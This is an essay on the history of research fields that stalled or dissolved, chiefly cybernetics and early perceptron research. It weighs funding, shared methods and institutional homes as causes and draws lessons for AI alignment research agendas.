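# Young research fields that stalled or dissolved, and what they suggest for AI alignment research

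## What it means for a research field to stall, be absorbed or take off

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was famous around 1950, when John von Neumann and Margaret Mead attended its conferences. Today most universities have no department for it. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation named molecular biology in 1938, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and it is now an ordinary degree subject.

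Theories of how sciences grow mostly fit cases like molecular biology. In *Interfield Theories*, the philosophers Darden and Maull (1977) noted that fields sometimes cease to exist but said they had not yet explored this. In *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik*, Schramm (2005) reviewed the literature on the rise and "disappearance" of cybernetics and found that models of how disciplines develop still did not fit this case.

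### What holds a field together

A research field is a group of researchers who share questions, read and cite one another, and train newcomers. Darden and Maull deliberately left the people out and defined a field by its contents: a central problem, accepted facts that bear on it, some expectation of what a solution would look like, and techniques. In genetics, the problem is to explain patterns of inheritance, and the characteristic technique is controlled breeding. Both definitions are useful because a field's researchers can scatter while others carry on with its problem and techniques, and its society can keep meeting long after the techniques have stopped producing much.

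A shared method is a procedure that different groups can apply and whose results they can compare. For example, two laboratories that cross the same strains of fruit fly should get the same ratios of offspring. Molecular biology began with several such methods. According to the bibliography entry *Molecular biology*, Weaver meant the name to describe the use of tools from the physical sciences (X-rays, radioisotopes, ultracentrifuges, mathematics) on living matter.

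Some statistical evidence suggests that agreement among insiders is a poor substitute for uptake by outsiders. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) followed 28,504 subfields of biomedicine and measured the distance, in the network of scientific collaborations, between the people who wrote a subfield's papers and the people who cited them. When that distance fell from one standard deviation above average to one below, the odds of an abrupt collapse in citations rose by 74% (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). They conjecture that close-knit groups share assumptions, methods and even materials, so outsiders are less likely to reproduce their findings.

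A field has an institutional home when it has its own departments, degrees, journals and permanent posts. Molecular biology has its own code in the US list of degree subjects, and North Dakota Insights' *Field of Study (6 Digit CIP): Molecular Biology (26.0204)* charts the earnings of local graduates in the subject. Bioethics acquired its home unusually fast. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, quotes a history of the subject in which none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. By contrast, the few cybernetics programmes at American universities usually closed when their founders retired or died, as Umpleby (2008) recalls in *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States*. There are exceptions to this decline, such as the Australian National University's School of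 Cybernetics, which presents itself as heir to the subject in *The new cybernetics*.

### How big is big enough

Critical mass is the size at which a field keeps going without its founders or first funder. A field takes off when it grows well past that size. Critical mass is harder to measure than to define, and the best-known numbers measure something slightly different.

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, studied single university groups. They assumed that a group's quality comes largely from pairs of colleagues who talk to each other. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so quality per head rises with N until the group reaches some size N_c, past which people can't keep up with all their colleagues and the curve flattens. A group still on the rising part of the curve gains more from an additional researcher than a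 large group does, but only if it already has more than N_c/2 members. Kenna and Berche call N_c/2 the critical mass. Using scores from the UK's 2008 research assessment, they estimated it at about 6 people in applied mathematics and about 13 in physics. They describe smaller groups as vulnerable to extinction, though their calculation uses no data on groups that closed. The idea is disputed even for single groups. *Academic research groups* (2015), which builds on the same model, reports that several citation analyses found no evidence of a threshold below which groups do poor work.

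*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) offers a more promising measure for whole fields. It maps nine fields as networks in which each point is an author and each link is a co-authorship. A field starts as separate clusters. At some size the clusters join, and from then on a chain of joint papers connects nearly all the field's authors.

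The growth of collaboration links gives a hint of when this happens. The number of links E grows roughly as N^α, where N is the number of authors, so the average author's number of collaborators, 2E/N, grows as N^(α − 1). If α is above 1, this average rises as authors join, and the clusters eventually connect. If α equals 1, the average stays constant. In the pair's earlier sample, only cold fusion, the claimed nuclear reaction at room temperature, had an exponent consistent with 1.

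The clusters joined at 18 authors in research on H5N1 influenza, 171 in quantum computing, 915 in string theory and 6,285 in sustainability science. With a range that wide, a rule of thumb for size is unlikely to work well. A message in the mailing-list thread Garfield (2004), *Question*, cites Thomas Kuhn's figure of about 100 members for a specialist community, "sometimes considerably less". That figure may fairly describe a typical specialty and still be useless as a threshold. Bettencourt and Kaiser think the transition comes once researchers share questions, concepts and methods. A field would then need a shared method to reach critical mass, but a connected network doesn't prove that the field could outlive its first funder.

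### Stalls, cliffs and endings

A field stalls when its people, funding or results stop growing while its main questions remain open. Cytology did not stall when it left behind its early question of what the basic units of organisms are, because nineteenth-century biologists had answered it with the cell theory. Cytologists moved on to how cells differ and what their parts do. Muehlhauser's example of molecular nanotechnology, the project of building things molecule by molecule, comes closer to a stall. He thinks that quarrels between its advocates and chemists plausibly stunted its growth while the technical questions were still open.

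Whether a field looks stalled depends on how its output is measured. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) plots each field's share of all papers on the preprint server arXiv, where the total doubles about every six years. A field whose share halves in six years is therefore posting about as many papers as before, so a steep fall on the chart can mean only that the field has stopped growing.

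A field can also grow again after it stalls. Heinze et al. (2013) traced the citations of research breakthroughs and found some growth paths with one peak and others with several. Decline can also be very slow. According to *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012), new topics in that part of physics spread within a few years but take decades to fade.

A funding cliff is an abrupt loss of most of a field's money. In the early 1970s the Mansfield Amendment stopped the US Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose, though civilian agencies could still fund it. Umpleby lists the leading American cybernetics laboratory among those that lost funding. At least in biomedicine, funding more often tapers off. Kang and colleagues found that papers in more than 80% of the subfields whose citations collapsed acknowledged new grants after the collapse.

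Dissolution means that a field stops existing as a separate community, whatever happens to its ideas. Absorption means that other fields take over the questions, methods or people of a dissolved or shrinking field. The draft note *Cybernetics* (1996) describes cybernetics as a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others", a phrase that covers both.

Fields that stop growing for good can end in at least four ways.

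- The central claim was wrong. Around 2000 the cardiologist Piero Anversa and his collaborators claimed that stem cells could regenerate heart muscle after a heart attack. Other researchers could not replicate the experiments, and journals retracted more than 30 papers. Kang and colleagues add that the collapse also hurt people who had been studying heart regeneration more rigorously.
- Nobody properly tested the claim. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them, rests on a claim that no one is yet in a position to check.
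- The work passed into other fields. Umpleby counts about four traditions that came out of cybernetics, one of which became part of computer science and another part of electrical engineering.
- The field survives at a small, steady size. The American Society for Cybernetics usually had fewer than 400 members. After 1987, when it narrowed its programme to "second-order" cybernetics, which studies the observer along with the thing observed, it had about 100 (small, then, if not perfectly steady).

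Cybernetics appears twice in that list, and I don't think either entry is a mistake, because other fields absorbed its ideas while its society survives on a small scale. The distinction between a wrong claim and an untested one is the easiest to miss, because in both cases outsiders see people leaving and fewer papers coming out.

### Suspected causes, and two rivals

When a young field stops, there are three most likely causes. A sudden loss of funding can scatter researchers before they finish anything or train successors. Without a shared method, groups can't check or build on each other's results, so the field accumulates positions instead of findings. Without an institutional home, there are no posts for students to move into, so no new generation replaces the founders.

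Stalling, being absorbed and taking off describe how a field is organised more than whether its ideas are true, a view that fits some work in sociology. In an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*), the sociologist Scott Frickel described a theory he had developed with Neil Gross. They argue that a movement to change a science is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs, places where its members can meet recruits over time, and a way of framing its ideas that matters to people already in the field. Frickel called the belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken", though he granted that new ideas are necessary.

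One rival explanation is that the ideas were weak. The same draft note credits cybernetics with a lot of good science and about a dozen useful ideas, but says that it doesn't hold together. Principia Cybernetica, a website by cyberneticians, is stronger evidence because they believe in the project. It says that general integration of the sciences "remains too abstract" and has not succeeded well enough for others to appreciate it. If the ideas were weak, the three suspected causes could all be symptoms. Funders would lose interest, departments would decline to hire, and no common procedure would appear because there would be nothing definite to apply one to.

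The other rival explanation is that the necessary tools did not exist yet, which can leave a good question unanswered for a long time. Molecular biology already had X-rays and ultracentrifuges when the Rockefeller money arrived, so we can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the tools.

The sources disagree about how these causes apply to cybernetics. Umpleby writes that there was "never agreement on fundamentals", which suggests that the field lacked a method or that its ideas were weak. Schramm holds that it had a programmatic core, almost a paradigm in the philosophy-of-science sense, but still failed to secure professorships, which suggests that the lack of an institutional home mattered more.

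### Why AI alignment researchers have reason to care

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It is young, and much of it consists of agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own problem, method and small group of people. Agent foundations, for instance, is mathematical and conceptual research on what an ideal or real agent is, meant to support the rest of alignment. An agenda can depend on a handful of researchers and one or two funders, so a retirement or a single grant decision may stop it. Funders have looked to history for help before. Muehlhauser chose his 2017 cases partly because they resembled the field of AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and he concluded that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres) often work. But most of the cases he highlights are movements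 that grew, so they are little help when an agenda has stopped growing and someone needs to know whether its claim failed, remains untested, or is being pursued elsewhere under another name. An agenda is also smaller than a field, so comparisons between the two will be loose in places.

### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on the causes, and each has a weakness.

- Histories built from archives and interviews give the order of events in one field, but, as Frickel said of case studies, they don't by design yield general knowledge.
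- Sudden funding cuts can serve as natural experiments, meaning events outside the researchers' control that change one factor at a time, except that funders may cut the fields that were already in trouble.
- Comparisons with successful fields depend on who picks the cases; Muehlhauser chose his partly by how available and helpful the histories were.
- Counts of papers suffer from survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed: Singh and colleagues kept 72 of their 175 fields, and required at least ten years of activity from each.
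- Insiders' reports come from people with a stake, and Umpleby, who trained at the laboratory that lost its funding, later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics.

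## Cybernetics, 1943 to 1976

Histories of cybernetics, which rest on letters, grant proposals, conference transcripts and participants' memories, disagree about when the field declined. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, dates the end of classical cybernetics to about 1954. Umpleby gives more weight to a loss of government money in the early 1970s. The order of events matters because a cause that fits one of these dates may not explain the other.

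### Feedback

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, and a thermostat is a simple example. Suppose a heater warms a room by 3 degrees an hour, and the room loses 1 degree an hour to the outside. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The room gains 2 degrees an hour while the heater is on, so it takes one hour to reach 21°C and then two hours to cool back to 19°C. The heater therefore runs for one hour in three.

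Now someone opens a window, and the room starts losing 2 degrees an hour. Warming up takes two hours and cooling down takes one, so the heater runs for two hours in three. Nobody has adjusted the thermostat, and it has no information about the window. It just turns the heater on at the lower setting and off at the upper one. That keeps the room warm until the loss reaches 3 degrees an hour, when the heater can't raise the temperature even by running constantly.

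The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby went a step further with a machine he called the homeostat. A thermostat follows one fixed rule, but the homeostat had to find a rule that worked. It consisted of several connected units, and when a unit's reading left its permitted range, the machine changed its own connections at random until all the readings settled. Ashby thought that living things adapt in much the same way. When he presented his work on adaptation to other cyberneticians, the engineer Julian Bigelow said that it might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what".

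### The Macy conferences

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to these questions through the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach an aircraft's height, and in that time the aircraft might fly two miles. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow worked on a machine to predict an aircraft's position from its earlier path.

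In 1943 Norbert Wiener, Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which explained purposeful behaviour by ordinary cause and effect, without a future goal acting on the present. In the same year the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", which gave a mechanical account of thought. It treated each neuron as a unit that either fires or doesn't. A neuron that fires only when two others fire together then computes "A and B", and a network of such units can compute more complicated statements.

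The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation then paid for ten conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953, and McCulloch chaired them. By 1949 the participants included psychiatrists, engineers, zoologists, ethnologists, mathematicians and philosophers. That year the Viennese physicist Heinz von Foerster joined them and suggested that the conferences take the name "cybernetics" from Wiener's 1948 book.

According to Umpleby's *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, the first five meetings produced conflicts, hurt feelings and misunderstandings, but no proceedings. The printed record therefore begins halfway through the series. For *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), the historian Heims first tried to trace what each of the social scientists had contributed to their own discipline, but the study "would not cohere", and he found much of their social science unconvincing as science. He organised the book around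 the participants' conversations instead.

Wiener's book became a bestseller, which worried him. He had warned in it that friends who hoped to extend his methods to anthropology, sociology and economics were too optimistic, but some of the most enthusiastic participants came from those fields.

In 1951 Wiener broke with McCulloch, Pitts and their colleague Jerome Lettvin. Pitts and Lettvin had sent him a joking letter about their new laboratory, and he responded by telegraphing a colleague that he was ending all connection with their projects. Malapi-Nelson, who draws on a 2005 biography of Wiener, reports that Wiener's wife had told him the night before that young men in McCulloch's circle had seduced their daughter, a story Malapi-Nelson treats as the wife's invention. Much of this account comes from people close to the quarrel, and Lettvin did not hear the explanation until ten years later,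 from Rosenblueth. There is less doubt about the damage. Pitts burned his doctoral research and withdrew from other people, and Wiener never worked with the group again. Von Neumann had also stopped coming to the conferences by 1951.

A British comparison counts against blaming the end of the movement on this quarrel. The Ratio Club, a dining and discussion group of British cyberneticians, met regularly from 1949 to 1951, four times in 1953, three times in 1954 and twice in 1955. After one reunion in 1958 it never met again. Its members had no part in the American quarrel, and they had no official government funding to lose, since they pursued cybernetics mostly in their spare time. Malapi-Nelson passes on mundane reasons for the club's end: travel was expensive, members got home late, which annoyed their wives, and the subject lost its excitement once it was respectable.

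### Four traditions and a small society

Each of Umpleby's four traditions began with different members of the Macy generation. The work of Alan Turing and von Neumann led to computer science, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. Wiener's work led to control engineering, which covers mechanisms from thermostats to automated assembly lines. McCulloch's questions about the brain and knowledge led to second-order cybernetics. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead took the ideas into anthropology, psychology and family therapy. Computing and control engineering soon had strong professional societies under other names, so most people who kept calling themselves cyberneticians came from the other two traditions.

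Cybernetics and AI separated in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that the mathematician John McCarthy organised. Umpleby describes the split as one between people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to build useful machines. Researchers also had to choose between writing out a procedure for a computer to follow and building a large network that organised itself by learning from its surroundings. Nobody at the time knew how to build such a network, so the AI researchers chose to write procedures. The two groups had little to do with each other afterwards.

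A Washington lunch club whose members included staff of the Central Intelligence Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference. The society owed more to the Cold War than to the Macy conferences. The Soviet government was spending generously on cybernetics, hoping to use it to run a planned economy, and some American officials had begun to talk of a "cybernetics gap". The National Science Foundation helped to pay for the society's *Journal of Cybernetics*. At the society's first conference, Mead recalled that the Macy participants had hoped for a common language in which different disciplines could work on human problems, and said that "instead, the whole thing fragmented."

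In the early 1970s the society quarrelled with the journal's publisher, went to arbitration and lost. The publisher carried on without it and printed mainly engineering papers, while the society's members were moving towards biology and social science. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, and a dispute among its officers led to a rival association in Philadelphia. The two reunited a few years later, but membership stayed in the low hundreds at best, and although a society like this could keep people in touch, it couldn't offer students careers.

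### The end of the Biological Computer Laboratory

Von Foerster opened the Biological Computer Laboratory on 1 January 1958 in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and Ashby joined him in 1961. For more than a decade the laboratory was the leading centre of cybernetics in the United States. Its staff built machines that imitated perception, such as the Numarete, which used photocells working in parallel to count the objects in front of it. By 1969 the laboratory's projects ranged from many-valued logic to the brains of salamanders.

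The university paid only a fraction of the laboratory's costs, and even the secretary's wage came out of research money. Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* reprints a list of 25 grants and contracts for 1958 to 1974. Fifteen came from the US Air Force, eleven of them from its Office of Scientific Research. Although the laboratory had a permanent professor and a building, it depended heavily on the goodwill of a few officials in Washington.

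The best evidence for what happened next is the letters that Heinz and Mai von Foerster exchanged with Gotthard and Mieke Günther. Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher, had worked on logic at the laboratory since 1961. Müller prints the letters in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, with an appendix of grant proposals.

The trouble began when the Air Force office closed its Directorate of Information Sciences. The two officials who had backed this kind of research, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, lost their positions. Ernst von Glasersfeld, who held a contract from the directorate at the University of Georgia, recalled that the officials had promised to renew it with more money. On 6 January 1970, after a holiday, he learned by telegram that there had been no money since December.

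In June 1970 Günther asked von Foerster what chance the group had of surviving. Von Foerster answered in July that he was in Washington nearly every second week, looking for a new sponsor while officials kept closing "old doors". He and his staff were writing proposals until well past midnight. He was also trying to get as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs, so that he would be free of them the next year. In August the department head told Günther that the Air Force would not support his new proposal, which ended his grant.

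Müller's appendix gives the dates and amounts of the laboratory's own proposals, and his list of sponsors suggests which ones were funded.

| Date | Sent to | Project | Sum requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | US Office of Education | Cognitive Memory | $139,000 for one year | No grant listed after August 1970 |
| August 1970 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Toward Direct Access Intelligence Systems | $69,875 for the first of two years | Grant of this title from October 1970 |
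| June 1971 | Same office | Continuation of the same project | $50,000 for the first of two years | At most one year, since the grant ended in September 1972 |
| October 1971 | National Science Foundation | Public Cognitive Computer Systems | Not listed | No grant listed |
| February 1972 | National Science Foundation | Cognitive Technology | $917,841 over four years | No grant listed |
| June 1972 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Beyond Numerical Computers | $99,906 | No grant listed |
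| June 1973 | POINT, a foundation in San Francisco | Cybernetics of Cybernetics | $16,000 | Funded for one year |

The Air Force money therefore shrank over more than two years, although the directorate had closed all at once. Two of the seven proposals clearly led to grants. The applications also became bolder as the money ran out. Von Foerster and his colleagues now wanted to build public information systems that ordinary people could question in plain language, and that would add each new question to their database. Looking back, he thought they had an extremely good chance of success, but the anonymous referees disagreed. One doubted that the proposed machines could cope with the known range of human perception, and another, apparently a social scientist, doubted that the project would be any use to society. A third called the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe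 my reaction".

By August 1972 only one employee, Kathy, was left, and von Foerster paid her wages and all the other expenses himself. Six weeks later his wife wrote that he had no secretary. In May 1973 he visited the last government office that had not yet turned him down and learned that it did not intend to help. He did not want to spend his last working years teaching basic electrical engineering courses.

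In the summer of 1974 von Foerster told the head of department, who by his account gave an audible sigh of relief, that he would leave that autumn. Relations with the university had been poor since about 1969, when parents protested about drugs and obscenities in a publication by students on one of his courses, and he had to justify himself at a hearing. He still had twelve graduate students but no successor to take over the laboratory. Its staff offered the instruments to other laboratories and sent papers to the university archives.

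Sources differ on when von Foerster retired. Umpleby gives 1976, the year von Foerster turned 65, and von Foerster himself seems to have remembered it that way. But Mai von Foerster was already writing about life after his retirement in a letter from October 1974, and letters written at the time are better evidence than recollections. The later date probably refers to the laboratory, which the university closed completely about two years after he left, or perhaps to a formal retirement at 65. Malapi-Nelson says the laboratory closed in 1970, which can't be right because the crisis only began that year.

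### Which explanation fits which events

Müller concludes that the laboratory declined because of "a lack of funding only". The letters confirm that the sponsor disappeared, the money ran down, and the director gave up. They are weaker evidence that funding was the only cause, because they come from one family writing to sympathetic friends. They also don't explain why other funders refused. Müller's earlier history gives some reasons, including hostile referees, bad relations with the university, and a shift from directly useful results towards the theory of knowledge. Lack of money explains the closure of one laboratory well, but it doesn't explain why the Macy group had broken up some twenty years earlier.

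Umpleby attributes the laboratory's loss of support to the Mansfield Amendment, the restriction on military research money described in the previous section. Von Foerster told the military that research on cognition had no military application, which made the laboratory ineligible. The timing fits, though the Air Force kept funding the laboratory until 1972, and Glasersfeld thought that Wooster and Swanson lost their posts mainly because they were civilians in a military office. The amendment also doesn't explain why the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, gave the laboratory no grant in the 1970s. Umpleby says the officials running the foundation's applied research programme did not know the history of cybernetics or how to continue it. If so, cybernetics had too little standing by 1972 to win a grant outside its old circle of sponsors.

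His other two explanations, the lack of degree programmes and the lack of agreement on fundamentals, point to earlier causes. The first explains why the laboratory could not continue without its director. In its first decade it did almost no teaching and had no curriculum, so its students trained on particular projects. But the lack of degree programmes doesn't explain the split with AI, which had none in 1956 either.

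The disagreement on fundamentals fits the Macy years better. Umpleby relies here on a dissertation by Eric Dent, who found that each systems field had broken with classical science on a different combination of eight points, such as causality, self-organisation and the role of the observer. Each then developed its own language and methods. The same lack of common ground existed inside the laboratory. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, a frequent guest, could not remember anything one would call a laboratory meeting. He said that von Foerster understood all the groups, but that they did not all understand one another.

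*What Ever Happened to Cybernetics?* (Scrivener, 2003) quotes the writer Kevin Kelly at length on three more causes. Kelly says that AI took the money and the graduate students, that cyberneticians could not get enough computer time to test their ideas, and that the turn to studying the observer led to an endless regress. Malapi-Nelson disputes the first cause, arguing that cybernetics was largely dead when AI's leaders attacked neural networks in 1969. That is true of the Macy group but not of the laboratory, which was still applying for grants in 1972, and Müller suspects that one of its fiercest referees was close to the AI researchers at MIT. The lack of computer time is more plausible, since it fits the choice AI researchers faced in 1956. Kelly is a journalist summing up in a few paragraphs, though, and Scrivener finds at least one mistake. Kelly doubted that anyone had written an English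 textbook of cybernetics, but Ashby had.

Malapi-Nelson himself blames a flaw in the theory. He argues that cyberneticians learned about minds and living things by building machines that behaved like them, but also defined a machine by its behaviour, regardless of what it was made of. On that definition, nobody strictly needs to build the machine, and the method loses its point. He thinks this happened to two of the best people in the field.

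- Ashby followed the homeostat with a more complicated machine called DAMS. He watched it for two years, it never settled into any stable pattern, and he gave up building machines for the study of abstract systems.
- Von Neumann decided that a faithful model of the brain would be too complex for anyone to handle, so he turned to something simpler, a machine that could copy itself. Weight, friction and heat defeated his physical design, and he replaced it with a purely mathematical one.

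This is the only explanation here that deals with the ideas themselves, and its dates fit the early 1950s, before any funding cut. But it generalizes from two people to a whole movement, and Malapi-Nelson offers no letters from other members who left for this reason. Moving from hardware to mathematics did not harm computer science, which took up much of von Neumann's work, and von Foerster's group was still building machines in the 1960s. DAMS does suggest that the homeostat's method did not scale up, which would have been a serious problem even without the philosophical argument.

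*The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), by the historian Ronald Kline, describes a gradual loss of unity and scientific standing. This account covers the longest stretch of events, from the quarrels at the Macy conferences to the society's lost journal and the refusals of 1972, but it comes close to describing the decline without explaining it. *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond* (Whitaker, 2003), a history on the society's own website, attributes the decline to success, because newer fields took the useful parts and people forgot where those had come from. This could explain why the name faded while control engineering and computing grew, but not why von Foerster's laboratory closed.

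According to Umpleby, Kline holds that cybernetics in the United States ended in 1975. Umpleby disagrees and points to a revival, mostly in Europe. Admirers founded a Heinz von Foerster Society in Vienna in 2000. The journal *Constructivist Foundations* began in 2005 and in 2016 published a special issue in reply to Kline. In 2010 an international federation of systems researchers set up its own academy because national academies kept choosing members from older disciplines. The new academy has since elected more than 70 people. Umpleby concedes that cybernetics has no university programmes or government research funding in the United States.

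## Perceptron research before and after 1969

AI researchers set self-organising networks aside in 1956, but by 1960 two American groups could train a small one. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt called his version the perceptron, and for a few years it attracted funding, press coverage and imitators. Most of the leading researchers had left the field by about 1966, three years before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, the book usually said to have killed it.

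Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reconstructed this history from technical reports and from interviews he held in the United States in 1989 with researchers on both sides of the dispute and two officials who had handled the funding. Rosenblatt had died in 1971, and neural networks had become fashionable again by the time of the interviews, which may have affected the witnesses' memories. Olazaran also assumes that technical superiority never explains who wins a scientific dispute, because the dispute settles what counts as superior. His account is therefore good at recovering the losers' arguments but less useful for judging whether they were wrong.

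### One unit and its limits

A neural network is a machine or program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In Rosenblatt's perceptron, sensory units detected light on a small grid, the "retina". Fixed wires connected them to association units, each of which fired if enough of its inputs were on. Adjustable connections led from the association units to the response units, which gave the answer. Researchers call the perceptron a single-layer network because only this last set of connections could change.

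A response unit adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If input i has the value vᵢ (1 for on, 0 for off) and its connection has the weight wᵢ, the unit fires when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ,

where θ is the threshold. To train the unit, someone shows it an example and changes each weight by η(t − o)vᵢ, where t is the right output, o is the actual output and η is a small step size. If the answer was right, t − o is zero and nothing changes.

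Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire only when both are on. Its threshold is 1 and its weights are 1.1 and 0.5. With only the first input on, the total is 1.1, so the unit fires when it shouldn't. With a step size of 0.2, the rule lowers the first weight to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged because that input was off. Now either input alone falls short of the threshold and both together give 1.4, so the unit has learned the task.

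Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gives all the right answers, the perceptron's learning rule will reach one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky later said that he hadn't believed the claim at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

The catch is the "if". A single unit can't compute exclusive-or, which means firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

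- With both inputs off, it stays silent: 0 < θ.
- With only the first on, it fires: w₁ ≥ θ.
- With only the second on, it fires: w₂ ≥ θ.
- With both on, it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights will work, so the learning rule would keep changing them forever.

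One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the exclusive-or problem. The hidden unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has weights of 1 and 1 from the inputs, −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5. It fires when only one input is on, because its total is 1, but not when both are on, because its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

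The limits of single-layer networks were known before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain them in an engineering journal in 1961, and he knew that extra layers would remove them. He also wrote that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers. The learning rule compares a unit's output with the right answer, but a trainer knows the right answer only for the output unit, not for the hidden units. Trial and error gives little guidance because each unit either fires or doesn't, so a small change to a weight usually leaves the network's answer unchanged.

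### Three groups and their machines

Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo and from 1959 at Cornell University, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. He believed that the connections between the eye and the brain form largely at random, so he connected his association units at random too. His Mark I machine had 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units.

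The Navy announced the perceptron project at a press conference in July 1958, before the machine existed. In a computer simulation, the perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field 97 times out of 100. This test was easier than it sounds. The perceptron grouped images by how much of the retina they shared, so it could not recognise a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape. Rosenblatt acknowledged this in print that year. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later likened the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he had made some bold predictions to them himself.

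Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff published their own learning rule in 1960. It corrects each weight in proportion to the error, measured on the weighted sum before the threshold is applied. Widrow called a single unit using this rule an adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron". He once took an adaline to Rosenblatt's laboratory and solved a small problem with it. By his account, the Mark I struggled with the same problem, but he couldn't persuade Rosenblatt to give up random wiring.

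Rosenblatt recruited the Stanford Research Institute group in about 1959, when he turned up uninvited and asked the engineers Charles Rosen and Ted Brain to devise a better adjustable weight. The US Army then paid for a machine called Minos. Its lenses made 100 copies of each picture, and 100 masks picked out features such as lines and edges. Each of the 66 trainable units received all 100 resulting signals, so the machine had 6,600 adjustable weights.

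| Group | Machine | Adjustable weights | Weight hardware | What the group did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, Cornell | Mark I | 512 | Potentiometers turned by motors | Continued with perceptrons and added other projects |
| Widrow, Stanford | Madaline (many adalines) | 1,000 | "Memistors", resistors that change by electroplating | Adaptive antennas and filters |
| Rosen, Stanford Research Institute | Minos | 6,600 | Magnetic cores | Shakey, a mobile robot |

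In one early test, the Minos group trained the machine on 75 slides of military map symbols, with five slightly shifted or rotated copies of each of 15 symbols. After 75 rounds through the slides, it was still making about five errors a round. Then the slide projector broke and the group stopped. They had tested Minos only on the slides they trained it with, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones, which are usually harder. Olazaran found the surviving reports too incomplete to judge how well Minos worked overall.

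By the mid-1960s all three groups had run into the problem of how to train the earlier layers of a network. Rosenblatt's 1962 book lists it among 15 open problems. Widrow's group got around it by fixing the second layer, usually as a majority vote, and adjusting whichever first-layer unit was closest to changing its vote. They also had a procedure for adjusting both layers, which worked in experiments on a network of four units, but they couldn't guarantee its results or turn it into a general method. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Nils Nilsson, the main theorist on the Minos project, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed.

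### The 1969 book and the replies

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. They also limited how much of the retina any one association unit could receive input from, since such a machine was meant to combine many small, local observations. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity (whether the number of lit points is odd or even) only if at least one association unit sees the entire retina. Parity for two points is exclusive-or. They also proved that computing connectedness (whether the lit points form a single piece) requires some units to see a number of points that grows without limit as the retina grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to see many hundreds of points each.

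Their proof is simpler for perceptrons whose association units each see only a small disc of the retina. One version uses a figure with three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If both go down, the top line is separate. If one goes up and the other goes down, all three lines join into one piece.

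No disc is wide enough to cover both ends, so switching the left stroke from up to down changes the weighted sum by some amount a, and switching the right stroke changes it by some amount b, regardless of the stroke at the other end. Let s be the sum when both strokes go up. The perceptron must satisfy s < θ, s + a ≥ θ, s + b ≥ θ and s + a + b < θ. Adding the middle two inequalities gives 2s + a + b ≥ 2θ, but adding the outer two gives 2s + a + b < 2θ, so no weights will work. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the ends of a drawing in place of the inputs.

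These theorems still hold, but they don't cover networks with several adjustable layers. On those, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for many-layered machines.

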